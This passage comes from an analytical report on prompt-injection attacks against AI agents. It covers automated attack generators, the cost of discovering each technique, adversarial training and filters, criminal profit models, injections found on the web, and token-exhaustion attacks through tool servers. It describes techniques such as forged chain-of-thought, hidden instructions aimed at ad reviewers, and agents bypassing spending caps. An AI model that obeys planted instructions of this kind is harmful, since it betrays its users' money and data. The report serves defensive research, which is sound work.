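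This explains why RL-Hammer tends to settle on one pattern, as OpenAI's early attackers did before OpenAI trained them against several defenders. Letting the defenders learn also seems to keep attacks varied. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers were more likely to settle on a few strategies when only the attacker was learning.

The GPT-Red paper reports that the system's attacks are diverse, based on reading them. It doesn't count the techniques used, so GPT-Red cannot be placed in the coverage table above.

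Generators without training can also keep producing similar attacks if they reuse what worked. Damianakis and Psounis note that two of the seven strategies in PIMiner's library supply about 80% of the examples it shows its attacker. In AutoPI's seed strategy, 99% of successful attacks keep at least one of the fixed attack's techniques.

An unrestricted search can underuse a very effective technique. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts broke 40% of scenarios on Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the testers restricted the attacker to faking conversation turns, it broke 64%. Google now rewards its attacker for new manipulation techniques instead of new wordings, but it hasn't published its list of techniques or any coverage figures.

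### What people find

Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks from the IPI Arena contest into 27 strategies. They had a language model tag each attack with up to eight strategies, which gave more than 150,000 descriptions. They grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, had another model condense the clusters, and settled on the final list after reading the result. Because of this process, the 27 strategies aren't a count of human inventions and can't be compared with AutoPI's 31 techniques.

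Contestants had some success with all 27 strategies on the list, and 24 of the strategies had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. Attempts combined four strategies on average, so these rates don't show how well each would work alone.

The Holodeck template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, but it adds only one idea to the total.

People seem to use techniques that standard tests neglect. In LLMail-Inject, a contest to attack an email agent protected by live defenses, Damianakis and Psounis found structural spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering far more often than in existing attack datasets. The usual benchmarks for agents' defenses cover only two to four of the six classes of technique. A contest can therefore reveal gaps in a fixed test even if every technique used in the contest is already known.

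### Who discovered the fake chain-of-thought attack?

The fake chain-of-thought attack is the best-documented case of people and software finding the same attack. The planted text imitates the model's own reasoning, so the model may treat the attacker's plan as a conclusion it has already reached.

Wallace and colleagues say the attack was new when GPT-Red discovered it, and that Ye and colleagues discovered it independently at about the same time. But contestants in the IPI Arena had used fake reasoning in 13,878 attempts in late 2025, before either group published. It succeeded in 4.3% of those attempts, the highest rate of any strategy in the contest. Wallace and colleagues don't date GPT-Red's discovery, so it's unclear whether GPT-Red or the contestants found the attack first, but the case is poor evidence that software finds attacks that people miss.

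GPT-Red's contribution may have been to make the attack stronger. In a set of fake chain-of-thought attacks that GPT-Red generated, 94.8% succeeded against GPT-5.1. This isn't a fair comparison with the contestants' 4.3% success rate, because GPT-Red's set contained direct injections and the contest used indirect ones. The attack also seems hard to find by trial and error, since it emerged only late in training in OpenAI's self-play experiments, after simpler attacks.

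Whether forged reasoning, the attack OpenAI considered novel, counts as a new technique depends on the list used. Dziemian and colleagues list it separately, while Damianakis and Psounis treat it as one way of fabricating conversation turns, which is a form of structural spoofing. By their count, it would add nothing to the coverage of a generator that had already faked a user's message.

### The cost of a new technique

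The Qwen3.6-35B runs allow a rough estimate of the computing cost per technique. The costs in the table use the same invented price of $2 per GPU-hour as before and include idle time and any training.

| Generator | GPU-hours | Techniques | Compute per technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, list without rewrites | 29 | 26 | $2.23 |
| AutoDojo, without Workspace | 51 | 21 | $4.86 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 96 | 31 | $6.19 |
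| Climbing the Hill | at least 141 | 21 | at least $13 |
| AutoPI, seed strategy | 145 | 20 | $14.50 |
| PIMiner | about 222 | 22 | about $20 |

The cost of each new technique rises quickly, which these averages don't show. AutoPI already had 26 techniques when its rewriting phase added five more, using another 67 GPU-hours. Those five cost about $27 each, 12 times the average for the first 26.

A robust target raises the cost much further. On Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI's fixed first attack contains five techniques, and the rest of the full sweep added four more. At $0.05 per agent run, those four cost about $560 each to find. This estimate is based on only two additional broken scenarios, so one more or one fewer could change it greatly.

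For ASPIRE, He and colleagues report model costs of $0.23 to $2.00 per vulnerability, depending on the attack model and the benchmark. It isn't clear whether they count every successful test or only unique vulnerabilities. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacker, the cost was $0.51 on AgentDojo and $2.00 on AgentDyn. If ASPIRE ran its maximum of 128 tests in each of the seven simulated settings, about 410 tests succeeded, more than four for each unique vulnerability. In that case, if the reported costs are per success, a unique vulnerability cost about $4.45. Either way, the figure is for a new combination, which usually reuses one of the same six methods.

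The IPI Arena's five widely applicable templates give a very rough estimate of what it costs for people to find a new one. Each of the first four came from only one contestant, while nine people submitted versions of the fifth. By the Good–Turing estimate, with contestants in place of attempts, each additional contestant would find 4/464 of a new template on average, so finding one more would take about 116 more people. At $86 in prize money per person, that is about $10,000 per template, excluding the contestants' unpaid time and the cost of running the contest. The estimate assumes that new contestants would be as skilled and active as the existing ones.

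AutoPI starts from a list whose sub-techniques come mostly from attacks that others had already published, so the $6 pays for checking whether a known technique works on a particular model. The contest's $10,000 figure is for templates that worked across several scenarios, and some of their writers may have borrowed from known attacks too. The two figures therefore don't show that AutoPI finds for $6 the same techniques that cost $10,000 from people.

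The cost of inventing a technique that nobody has used before is unknown. GPT-Red is the most likely source of an estimate, but OpenAI has not published how much it cost to train or how many techniques it invented.

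## What it costs to turn found attacks into stronger agents

Finding a working attack makes an agent safer only if the company reproduces the attack, changes the agent, checks that the agent still does its job and releases the new version. Automation makes it much cheaper to reproduce attacks and produce training examples, but it helps less with the other steps.

### From a working attack to a new release

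Rerunning an attack 20 times automatically costs $1, as estimated above, so reproducing 7,000 attacks like the earlier email that makes an agent forward an invoice to a stranger would cost $7,000. People still have to check that the software scores the runs correctly. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, read 1,024 replies by hand and found that one benchmark's official check had wrongly counted 67 of them as successful attacks. The check looks for a particular word and matches it even inside longer words, the way "cat" appears in "indicate".

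Developers can also rerun attacks to decide how to use each one. Wallace and colleagues measured how often each attack in a set from GPT-Red worked, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing.

The company then has to either train the model to ignore emails like this one or redesign the product, for example by having the agent ask the user before it writes to a new address. A redesign doesn't need thousands of examples, but engineers have to work it out for each product, and users have to answer an extra question. After GPT-Red broke the vending-machine agent, OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were still in testing when it announced the result in July 2026.

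Next, the company tests whether the change has made the agent less useful. It would need about 3,800 tasks for each version of the agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 88% of tasks completed, or fewer if both versions did the same tasks. The runs would cost less than $400, but writing the tasks would be expensive, because AgentDojo has only 97 user tasks and someone would have to write the rest, with a success check for each.

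Customers bear some of the cost of a release. Those who have built an agent on the old model have to test it again on the new one, and the attack still works on their agent until they switch.

### The price of a training run

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks to teach it to resist them. The cheapest way is to use simple, fixed attacks, as Meta-SecAlign's developers did in 2025. They reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but an evolutionary search run by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 96% of scenarios.

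Chen and colleagues instead attack the model while it trains. For each of 19,157 examples, one language model writes eight injections, the model in training responds to them, and another language model scores the responses. After 30 rounds, the model trains on the best of the 240 injections. It learns to give the response that the original model gave to the same text without the injection, so nobody has to write the right answers.

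Training Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, took 18 hours on 16 GPUs. That is 288 GPU-hours, or $576 at the invented price of $2 per GPU-hour used earlier. This figure excludes the fees for the two hosted models that wrote and scored the attacks. At an invented fee of a tenth of a cent per attack, the 4.6 million attacks would cost about $4,600, about eight times as much as the GPUs.

The researchers then reused the stored attacks to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. This took only 56 GPU-hours ($112) because it needed no new search. They tested the result with a search of up to 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios:

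| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| No added training | 65 of 80 |
| Meta-SecAlign's method | 63 of 80 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 7 of 80 |

The model did about as well as before on nine tests of usefulness. However, the method assumes that the software around the model correctly marks which text is untrusted, and the AgentDojo tests also repeated the user's request after that text.

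A good set of attacks is therefore expensive to produce but cheap to reuse, at least for models like these two.

### What training did for GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6's results vary widely with how much the test resembles its training on GPT-Red's attacks:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| GPT-Red's new attacks on OpenAI's copy of the IPI Arena | under 4% succeeded |
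| Stored human attacks from the IPI Arena | none succeeded |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and an entire field, agentic coding | the model resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% |

The first result means that about one attack in 2,000 succeeded. On the held-out tests, attacks still succeeded between 11% and almost 50% of the time. Those tests were deliberately hard, since they included the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks. Wallace and colleagues also say that scoring errors keep any model from reaching 100% on some tests.

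The low figures mostly come from tests with the attacker that helped train the model, so they may not apply to other attackers. The Climbing the Hill attacker, which never trained against GPT-5.6 Sol, still succeeded about once in 34 attempts, though on different scenarios.

Training can work well against a known technique. GPT-Red's direct fake chain-of-thought attacks succeeded 94.8% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 4.1% of the time against GPT-5.6, though other changes between the two models may have contributed to the drop.

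OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities are unaffected and that it tested whether the model refuses too many legitimate requests, but its announcement gives no figures for either.

### Why more attacks can train a weaker agent

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different group from ASPIRE, tested whether a larger collection of attacks produces a more robust agent. The researchers ran two attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice scenarios. PISmith succeeded in 69% of the scenarios and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33% and collected 4,282.

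The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B on each collection, in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the injection. In supervised fine-tuning, it copies what the original model did when there was no injection. They then tested the copies on 40 AgentDojo scenarios, using three attacks the copies had not seen. Two of these attacks could make about 250 attempts per scenario. The table shows the result of whichever attack did best, and how many of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks each copy completed with no attack present. The original model completed 60.

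| Source of attacks | Number of attacks | Hijacked, reinforcement learning | Hijacked, fine-tuning | Tasks done, reinforcement learning | Tasks done, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 11 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 53 of 97 | 48 of 97 |
| PISmith | 7,132 | 19 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 59 of 97 | 52 of 97 |
| PIPETTE | 8,299 | 8 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 58 of 97 | 57 of 97 |

With reinforcement learning, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.5% for RL-Hammer's. PISmith's collection also gave worse results in both tests on Llama 3.1 8B, and so in three of the four comparisons overall.

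The study is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a stronger agent, but only weak evidence that a larger collection usually makes an agent weaker. Apart from the gap of eight scenarios, the differences were only one or two scenarios. Even the gap of eight falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance if the two sets of results are treated as independent. The 40 scenarios were also unusually hard to defend, since the researchers chose ones where simple attacks had already succeeded against the original Qwen3-4B, as Zorz points out.

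PIPETTE's own collection is the largest of the three and gave the best protection in all four comparisons, so size wasn't the problem. PIPETTE rewards its attack model for finding new techniques:

1. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers.
2. Software condenses these descriptions into a short list of basic strategies.
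3. Another language model rates how fully the list explains each new success. The worse the explanation, the larger the extra reward.
4. The software regularly updates the list, so a strategy stops earning the extra reward once it is familiar.

By this measure, PISmith and RL-Hammer found little new after the early part of their training. But nobody has compared the ratings with human judgments, and the three collections also differ in size and sampling. He and colleagues don't claim that a lack of variety is the only reason for the weaker results.

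Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar finding from another 2026 paper, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. When the researchers added attacks that clustered on two templates to a model's training, the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The paper's first author is also called He, and its method also rewards attacks that known strategies don't explain, so it may be part of the same line of research rather than independent confirmation.

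Results in *Antares-Smaug* (2026) suggest that training protects against attacks that look similar on the surface to the ones used in training. Training on four families of attack cut the success rate of unseen attacks written as ordinary sentences from 33.4% to 3.4%. For attacks that used unusual Unicode characters or flooded the model with text, the rate fell only from 25.4% to 20.2%. Training on one of the four families alone raised the success rate of unseen flooding attacks by 6.2 percentage points.

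These results strengthen the case for paying people, or a second generator, to look for techniques that the first generator misses.

### Side effects of training

Training can teach an agent to give up on the user's task whenever it reads something suspicious, even when there is no attack. In tests by He and colleagues, the original Llama 3.1 8B completed 39 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks. After fine-tuning on attacks from RL-Hammer or PISmith, it completed only 15 or 16.

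PIPETTE's full system also changes how the agent trains. Before each action, the agent checks whether the last text it read contains instructions and whether its planned action serves the user's request. The training gives credit for individual words, not just the whole run, so an agent that resists the attack but gives up on the task can learn which part was wrong. With this training, Qwen3-4B completed 63 tasks and Llama 40, slightly more than the original models.

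The stronger of two adaptive searches broke 28 of the 40 hard scenarios on the larger Qwen3.6-27B before this training and two after it. The attacks came from a model with only 4 billion parameters, and a larger budget might break more, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

Finding attacks also gets more expensive after each successful round of training. He and colleagues, who ran only one round, warn that a new attack model might have too few successes against the hardened agent to get started.

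Training against one kind of attack can also make an agent more vulnerable to another. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic reported that training to recognize injections in tool results made early versions of Claude Opus 5.5 more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes. A company that tested only tool results would have recorded an improvement. Every fix therefore needs testing on kinds of input it wasn't meant to affect, which adds to the cost even when the tests find nothing.

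### Filters

Companies can add a filter, such as the PIGuard classifier, without retraining the model. Nasr and colleagues ran their evolutionary search against several filters protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model:

| Filter | User tasks completed without an attack | Scenarios broken | Median attempts per broken scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 94% | 21 |
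| Model Armor | 59% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard gave the most protection, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it. PromptGuard barely reduced the agent's usefulness but gave little protection. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

How much a filter reduces the number of tasks an agent completes depends on how the filter is set up. In He and colleagues' tests, PIGuard didn't reduce the number of tasks Qwen3-4B completed when there was no attack. When there was one, the share of tasks completed fell from 44% to 34%, because the filter discarded the whole text, including information the agent needed.

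Some defenses also cost more every time the agent runs. MELON, which runs the agent twice, used 40% to 58% more tokens than the undefended agent. For a company that runs its agent a million times a day at $0.05 per run, a 40% increase would add $20,000 a day. An agent trained with PIPETTE used between 28% fewer and 16% more tokens, depending on the type of task. A company with enough traffic could recover the cost of a training run in a day.

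### Fixing the plan first

Another approach is to decide what the agent will do before it reads anything an attacker could have written. In a system called CaMeL, one model writes a plan using only the user's request. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the information the plan needs.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The agent's fixed plan is to read the file, find the amount and the account number, and make the payment. An instruction in the file to email a password has no effect, because the plan has no step for sending email. A forged bill could still supply the wrong account number, so a fixed plan isn't enough on its own.

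In He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, CaMeL reduced the average success rate of five fixed attacks from 33.3% to 1.7%. When not under attack, the agent completed 56 of the 97 tasks with CaMeL and 60 without it. That loss is small, but AgentDojo's tasks may suit this design. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the agent has to read the email before anyone can write the plan. Nasr and colleagues did not test such designs because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios, and they warn that the designs suit only a limited set of tasks.

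Damianakis and Psounis tested Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, three other systems that restrict what an agent may do. They took attacks that had broken an undefended Qwen3.6-35B and replayed them once against each system. Between 2.6% and 8.3% of the attacks worked again, but the systems reduced the share of user tasks completed by 18 to 32 percentage points. An attacker who adapted to the systems would probably do better.

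For an agent with a narrow job, such as paying bills from known suppliers, a fixed plan may be the cheapest fix, because the company doesn't have to find every way of wording an attack. A general assistant has to act on what it reads, so training is harder to avoid. A company can also combine a fixed plan with training.

### Success rates by number of attempts

Whichever fix a company chooses, its customers need to know how many attempts the finished agent can withstand. The table lists published figures for 2026 models, but not for the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each test uses its own scenarios and attackers, so rates from different tests can't be used to rank the models.

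| Model and test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, adaptive attacks written by the same model | 150 | 13% |
| The same test | Maximum budget | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, the same benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| The same test without safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |

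The Gemini figures come from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), which found Gemini 4 Argon to be the most robust model it tested. A tester who stopped at 150 attempts would have missed more than half of the scenarios where an attack eventually succeeded.

The measured success rate also depends on the attack method. In the same paper, an existing attack tool broke two of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, while the researchers' own method broke six within 25 attempts. A company could therefore report a third of the success rate by using the weaker tool.

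The Decoder reports the figures for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, and also reports that no attack on Opus 5 worked in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence), and more attempts or a better attacker could raise it.

The Opus 4.6 figures, from VentureBeat, separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the model itself. The safeguards lowered the share of successful attacks by about a quarter, but attackers still got through within 200 attempts more than half the time.

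## What an attack costs a real attacker

The costs described so far are a tester's. A criminal also has to learn how the target agent works, get it to read the attack text without attracting attention, and make money from the result. But criminals can copy attacks that other people paid to find, and they can ignore any weakness that costs more to exploit than it earns.

### What a test provides for free

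| What a test provides | What a real attacker has to do |
|---|---|
| The user's task | Guess it, or write an attack that suits many tasks |
| A place for the text | Get the text into an email, page or file that the agent will read |
| Details such as tool names | Find them out beforehand |
| The result of every attempt | Infer it, or practice on a copy of the agent |
| Any number of failures | Avoid filters, account bans and alert staff |
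| Credit as soon as the agent acts | Turn the action into money and keep it |

A real attacker would need separate reconnaissance to learn details such as tool names or the ID of a particular email, as Dziemian and colleagues point out.

Failure is also riskier outside a test. If each failed attempt on a live agent has a 1% chance of alerting someone, an attacker who fails 50 times has about a 60% chance of staying unnoticed. An attacker who works through all 529 attempts of AutoPI's full sweep has a 0.5% chance.

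Attackers can avoid this risk by practicing elsewhere. If the target is a product that anyone can buy, such as a browser agent, they can open an account, plant text in their own inbox and watch how the agent responds. They then know almost as much as a tester. An agent built for a single office, like the vending-machine agent, is harder to copy.

A provider may notice someone practicing attacks on its hosted model and ban the account, but nobody can ban an attacker who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately. Fabian (2026), who heads Google's red teams, predicted in August in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* that open-weight models would match that month's frontier models in cybersecurity ability within six to 12 months.

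An open model is more useful for writing attacks than for testing them, unless the target agent runs on the same model. Attacks that work on an open model may fail on a more robust one, as attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL did on Claude Opus 4.5, so attackers may still have to risk some failures on the real target.

### When an attack pays

Suppose an attacker spends D to discover an attack and c to place it in front of each agent. If the attack reaches N agents, works on a share p of them and earns v per success, it makes a profit when

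D + Nc < Npv.

Subtracting Nc from both sides gives D < N(pv − c). The term pv − c is the average profit per agent before the cost of discovery. If it is positive, the attacker breaks even at N = D/(pv − c) agents. If it is zero or negative, the attacker cannot recover the cost of discovery by reaching more agents.

The numbers below are invented. Placement costs 1 cent per agent and each success earns $5.

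| Discovery cost | Success rate | Profit per agent before discovery cost | Agents needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1% | 4 cents | 12,500 |
| $5 | 1% | 4 cents | 125 |
| $500 | 0.3% | 0.5 cents | 100,000 |
| $5 | 0.3% | 0.5 cents | 1,000 |
| Any amount | 0.1% | −0.5 cents | No number is enough |

The attack stops being profitable when its success rate falls to c/v, the cost of attacking one agent divided by the value of a success, which is 0.2% here. If hardening the agent lowers the rate from 1% to 0.3%, the attacker must reach eight times as many agents to recover the cost of discovering the attack. At a rate of 0.1%, the attack is unprofitable at any scale, even if discovery is free.

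Both discovery costs are plausible. The generators described earlier, which had all the advantages of a test setting, cost from about 12 cents per broken scenario on a weak target to $375 on a robust one.

### When cheaper discovery matters

Lowering the cost of finding an attack barely changes the profit from a very large campaign. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who reaches a million agents makes a profit of $39,500 if the attack costs $500 to find, and $39,995 if it costs $5.

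The cost of discovering an attack matters much more when the attacker can reach only a few agents. Suppose 1,000 small firms use the same accounting agent. If an attack on all of them earns $40 before the cost of discovery, it is worth finding for $5 but not for $500. Cheap discovery therefore exposes products that once had too few users to be worth attacking.

The cost of discovery also matters when attacks don't last. If the developer blocks each attack after it reaches 1,000 agents, the attacker loses $460 per attack when discovery costs $500 but earns $35 when it costs $5. Quick fixes can make a campaign unprofitable, but only while new attacks are expensive to find. Fabian similarly expects criminals to worry less about losing their tools as they become cheaper to make.

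Cheaper discovery doesn't help an attacker if it only finds attacks that succeed 0.1% of the time. But when searching is cheaper, the attacker can also search for longer and may find a better attack. One that works 0.5% of the time would be profitable again, and would break even at about 33,000 agents if it cost $500 to find.

The cost of discovering an attack may hardly affect whether an attacker pursues a single valuable target. If hijacking one company's agent is worth $50,000 and the attack has a one-in-ten chance of working, the attacker can spend up to $5,000 on discovery and placement without expecting a loss, so cutting the discovery cost from $500 to $5 makes little difference.

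### Placement costs and the value of a success

Placing an attack where an agent will read it costs more than sending one message. If an email costs a tenth of a cent and one recipient in ten has an agent that reads it, the attacker pays 1 cent per agent reached. If account bans also force the attacker to buy a new $1 email account for every 20 agents reached, placement costs another 5 cents per agent, and even the attack with a 1% success rate loses money. Email providers can therefore protect agents by banning accounts quickly, even if they know nothing about those agents.

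The value v is what the attacker keeps, which may be far less than the victim loses. If banks reverse nine out of ten fraudulent payments, a $50 theft earns the attacker only $5 on average. Spending caps can also lower v, but they are unreliable if the agent can change them, so a cap that the bank enforces would be safer. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten frontier models, and nine bypassed users' policies to lift spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

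A criminal who spends time attacking AI agents also gives up what that time could earn in ordinary hacking. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes one operator who used AI agents to automate more than 100 attacks, break into 27 organizations and steal over 600,000 credit-card records. The operator used agents as tools rather than hijacking other people's. As long as such attacks pay well, an injection has to do more than break even to be worth a skilled criminal's time.

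### Injections on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections. Most had little to do with theft:

| Apparent goal | Injections |
|---|---|
| Make the model produce garbage | 8,469 |
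| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Make the agent run a harmful command | 157 |
| Steal information | 13 |

One injection can have several goals. Another 2,632 injections had no clear purpose. Site operators placed 78% of the injections and visitors placed 1.4%, for instance in comments. An operator pays almost nothing to add a line to a page, and many operators seem to want to keep AI systems away rather than make money from them.

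Most of these injections also took almost no effort to discover, since 54 templates account for 95% of them. They can last a long time, too. Among affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection in that copy. A criminal who controls a popular page could therefore keep reaching new agents for months without paying for placement again.

Copied attacks of this kind rarely work, though. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models pages containing 100 of the injections and asked them to summarize the pages. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small open models and 0.6% for closed ones. These figures are poor estimates of p for a theft, because the models had no tools and switching a summary to German is easier than making a payment.

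The survey is strong evidence that crude injections are common, but skilled ones may be more common than it suggests. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, so they would have missed AutoDojo's forged invoice, which has no such phrase. Their crawler would also miss any injection that a site shows only to AI agents.

Google scanned the same public archive and found mostly pranks, attempts to promote websites, and efforts to deter AI readers. A few injections were simple attempts to steal data, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. In the same week, the security company Forcepoint reported live injections it had found in its own search, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

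Google's count of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and would triple in a year if that pace continued. Three months is too short to establish a trend, though, and Google gives only the percentage, so the count could still be tiny.

Google's explanation for the low level of activity fits the profit condition. Injections used to be difficult to develop, which kept D high, and hijacked systems often failed to carry out the harmful action, which kept p low. Google expects more attacks, and more sophisticated ones, because AI makes attacks cheaper and more capable agents are more valuable targets.

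### Criminal attempts and researchers' demonstrations

Some injections are clearly meant to get money. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes live web pages that try to make agents buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 to an attacker's account. If reaching an agent costs 1 cent, the attacker would recover the cost of placing the $5,000 request if one agent in 500,000 followed it. But few people are likely to let an agent spend that much without asking, and the payment company might reverse the transfer.

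Another page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments. It also contained hidden instructions for an AI ad reviewer to approve the page. Unit 42 found 24 injection attempts on it, which hid and worded the same instruction in different ways. An attacker who can't see which version works can include them all with almost no extra effort, which partly makes up for the lack of feedback.

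The scammer has to fool only one system, the ad reviewer, rather than thousands of users' agents, so N is small. But v may be large, because approval lets the scammer reach everyone who sees the ad. The page is evidence that a criminal attempted this attack, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a deployed ad reviewer.

Criminals may soon have less need to develop their own attacks. In July 2026, Proofpoint, another security company, described prompt injection tools for sale on underground forums, though it considered the tools still experimental. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that sellers offer them by subscription. Cybersecurity Dive reports a price of $150 a month for prompts hidden in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations.

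At a 1% success rate and the other invented numbers above, an attacker would recover the cost of a $150 subscription if the attacks reached 3,750 agents a month. An advertisement gives the seller's asking price, but it doesn't show that the tool works or that anyone has bought it. Unit 42 and Proofpoint also have a commercial interest in the threat because their companies sell protection against it.

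Researchers have broken deployed products more convincingly. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four teams broke AI agents in ten days in July 2026, including Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome. These demonstrations are evidence that the weaknesses exist, but much weaker evidence that attacks would be profitable, because researchers don't have to find victims, avoid the police or keep stolen money.

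A legitimate company can also inject prompts into other people's agents. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company had used these prompts as an anti-abuse measure. Placing prompts costs a cloud provider almost nothing when agents already connect to its services.

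### Attacks that run up an agent's bill

An attacker can also harm an agent's owner by making the agent do expensive, useless work. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, built an attack of this kind for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. The attacker controls the server that provides one of the tools:

1. The agent calls the tool for a legitimate reason.
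2. The server replies that the job has several parts and asks for another call. Each call has to include a long list that serves no purpose.
3. If the agent shortens the list, the server asks it to try again.
4. After the last part, the server returns the correct answer.

The user still gets the right answer, so the only signs of the attack are the delay and the bill. Zhou and colleagues used an automated search to adjust the server's text until agents reliably kept going. They tested six models on two sets of tasks. The table shows the largest and smallest increases, priced at an invented rate of $10 per million output tokens.

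| | Largest increase (Mistral Large) | Smallest increase (Seed-32B) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal output per query | 87 tokens | 1,298 tokens |
| Output under attack | 57,255 tokens | 85,037 tokens |
| Increase | 658-fold | 66-fold |
| Normal cost | $0.0009 | $0.013 |
| Cost under attack | $0.57 | $0.85 |

The widely quoted 658-fold increase is so large mainly because Mistral Large normally wrote very little. Seed-32B had the smallest increase but a larger bill than Mistral Large. The table's costs exclude input tokens, which also grow as the agent rereads a longer conversation at each step.

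Across the tests, the agents answered correctly in 76% to 96% of cases while under attack, compared with 84% to 100% without an attack. Monitoring models flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. Other work running on the same hardware slowed by about half on average, so an attack could also slow down service for customers who never used the malicious tool.

Zhou and colleagues ran the attack in a simulator, on tasks that needed only one tool. A real attacker would have to get agents to use a malicious server, or take over a server they already use. Caps on tokens or tool calls limited the damage but didn't reliably stop the attack, because it used as much of the allowance as it could. At $10 per million tokens, a cap of 10,000 output tokens would limit output costs to 10 cents per query.

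Ordinary thieves have little reason to use this attack. The victim's money goes to the model provider or the electricity company, so v is zero for the attacker and the attack is unprofitable at any scale. An extortionist could still profit by threatening it. A million queries would cost the victim about $570,000 at the Mistral Large figure. A competitor might also pay to raise a rival's costs.

Website owners who want to drive AI readers away also have a motive, and some already use cruder versions of the attack. Google found a page that lures AI readers to a second page, which streams text endlessly. Unit 42 found a blog post that tells models to print "cabbage" five million times. These owners don't need to earn anything from the attack, and adding the text to their sites costs almost nothing.

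## How cheaper attacks change the balance between attack and defense

The same software makes it cheaper for criminals to find attacks and for companies to find them first. One way to see who gains more is to measure how much a defender must spend to keep expected losses steady when the attacker's costs fall. The balance has shifted toward defenders if they can spend less than before, and toward attackers if, for example, attacks become half as expensive and the defender has to triple its spending.

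### When both sides search more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modeled a contest to find software flaws. A system has N flaws, each unit of effort finds one of them, and the two sides search at random. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found it. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker has on average

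A × (1 − D/N)

usable flaws. Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides search equally hard. If each finds 10, the attacker has nine usable flaws. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25, but if each finds 90, the number falls back to nine. More investment therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Two small searches rarely find the same flaws, while a very thorough defender leaves little for anyone else to find.

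The model can also measure the balance in dollars. In the invented example below, the attacker has a budget of $10,000, and the defender wants to leave no more than eight usable flaws on average.

| Cost of finding a flaw | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the defender must find | Defender's cost if only attackers get the lower price | Defender's cost if both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 | 20 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
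| $500 | 20 | 60 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| $250 | 40 | 80 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| $125 | 80 | 90 | $90,000 | $11,250 |

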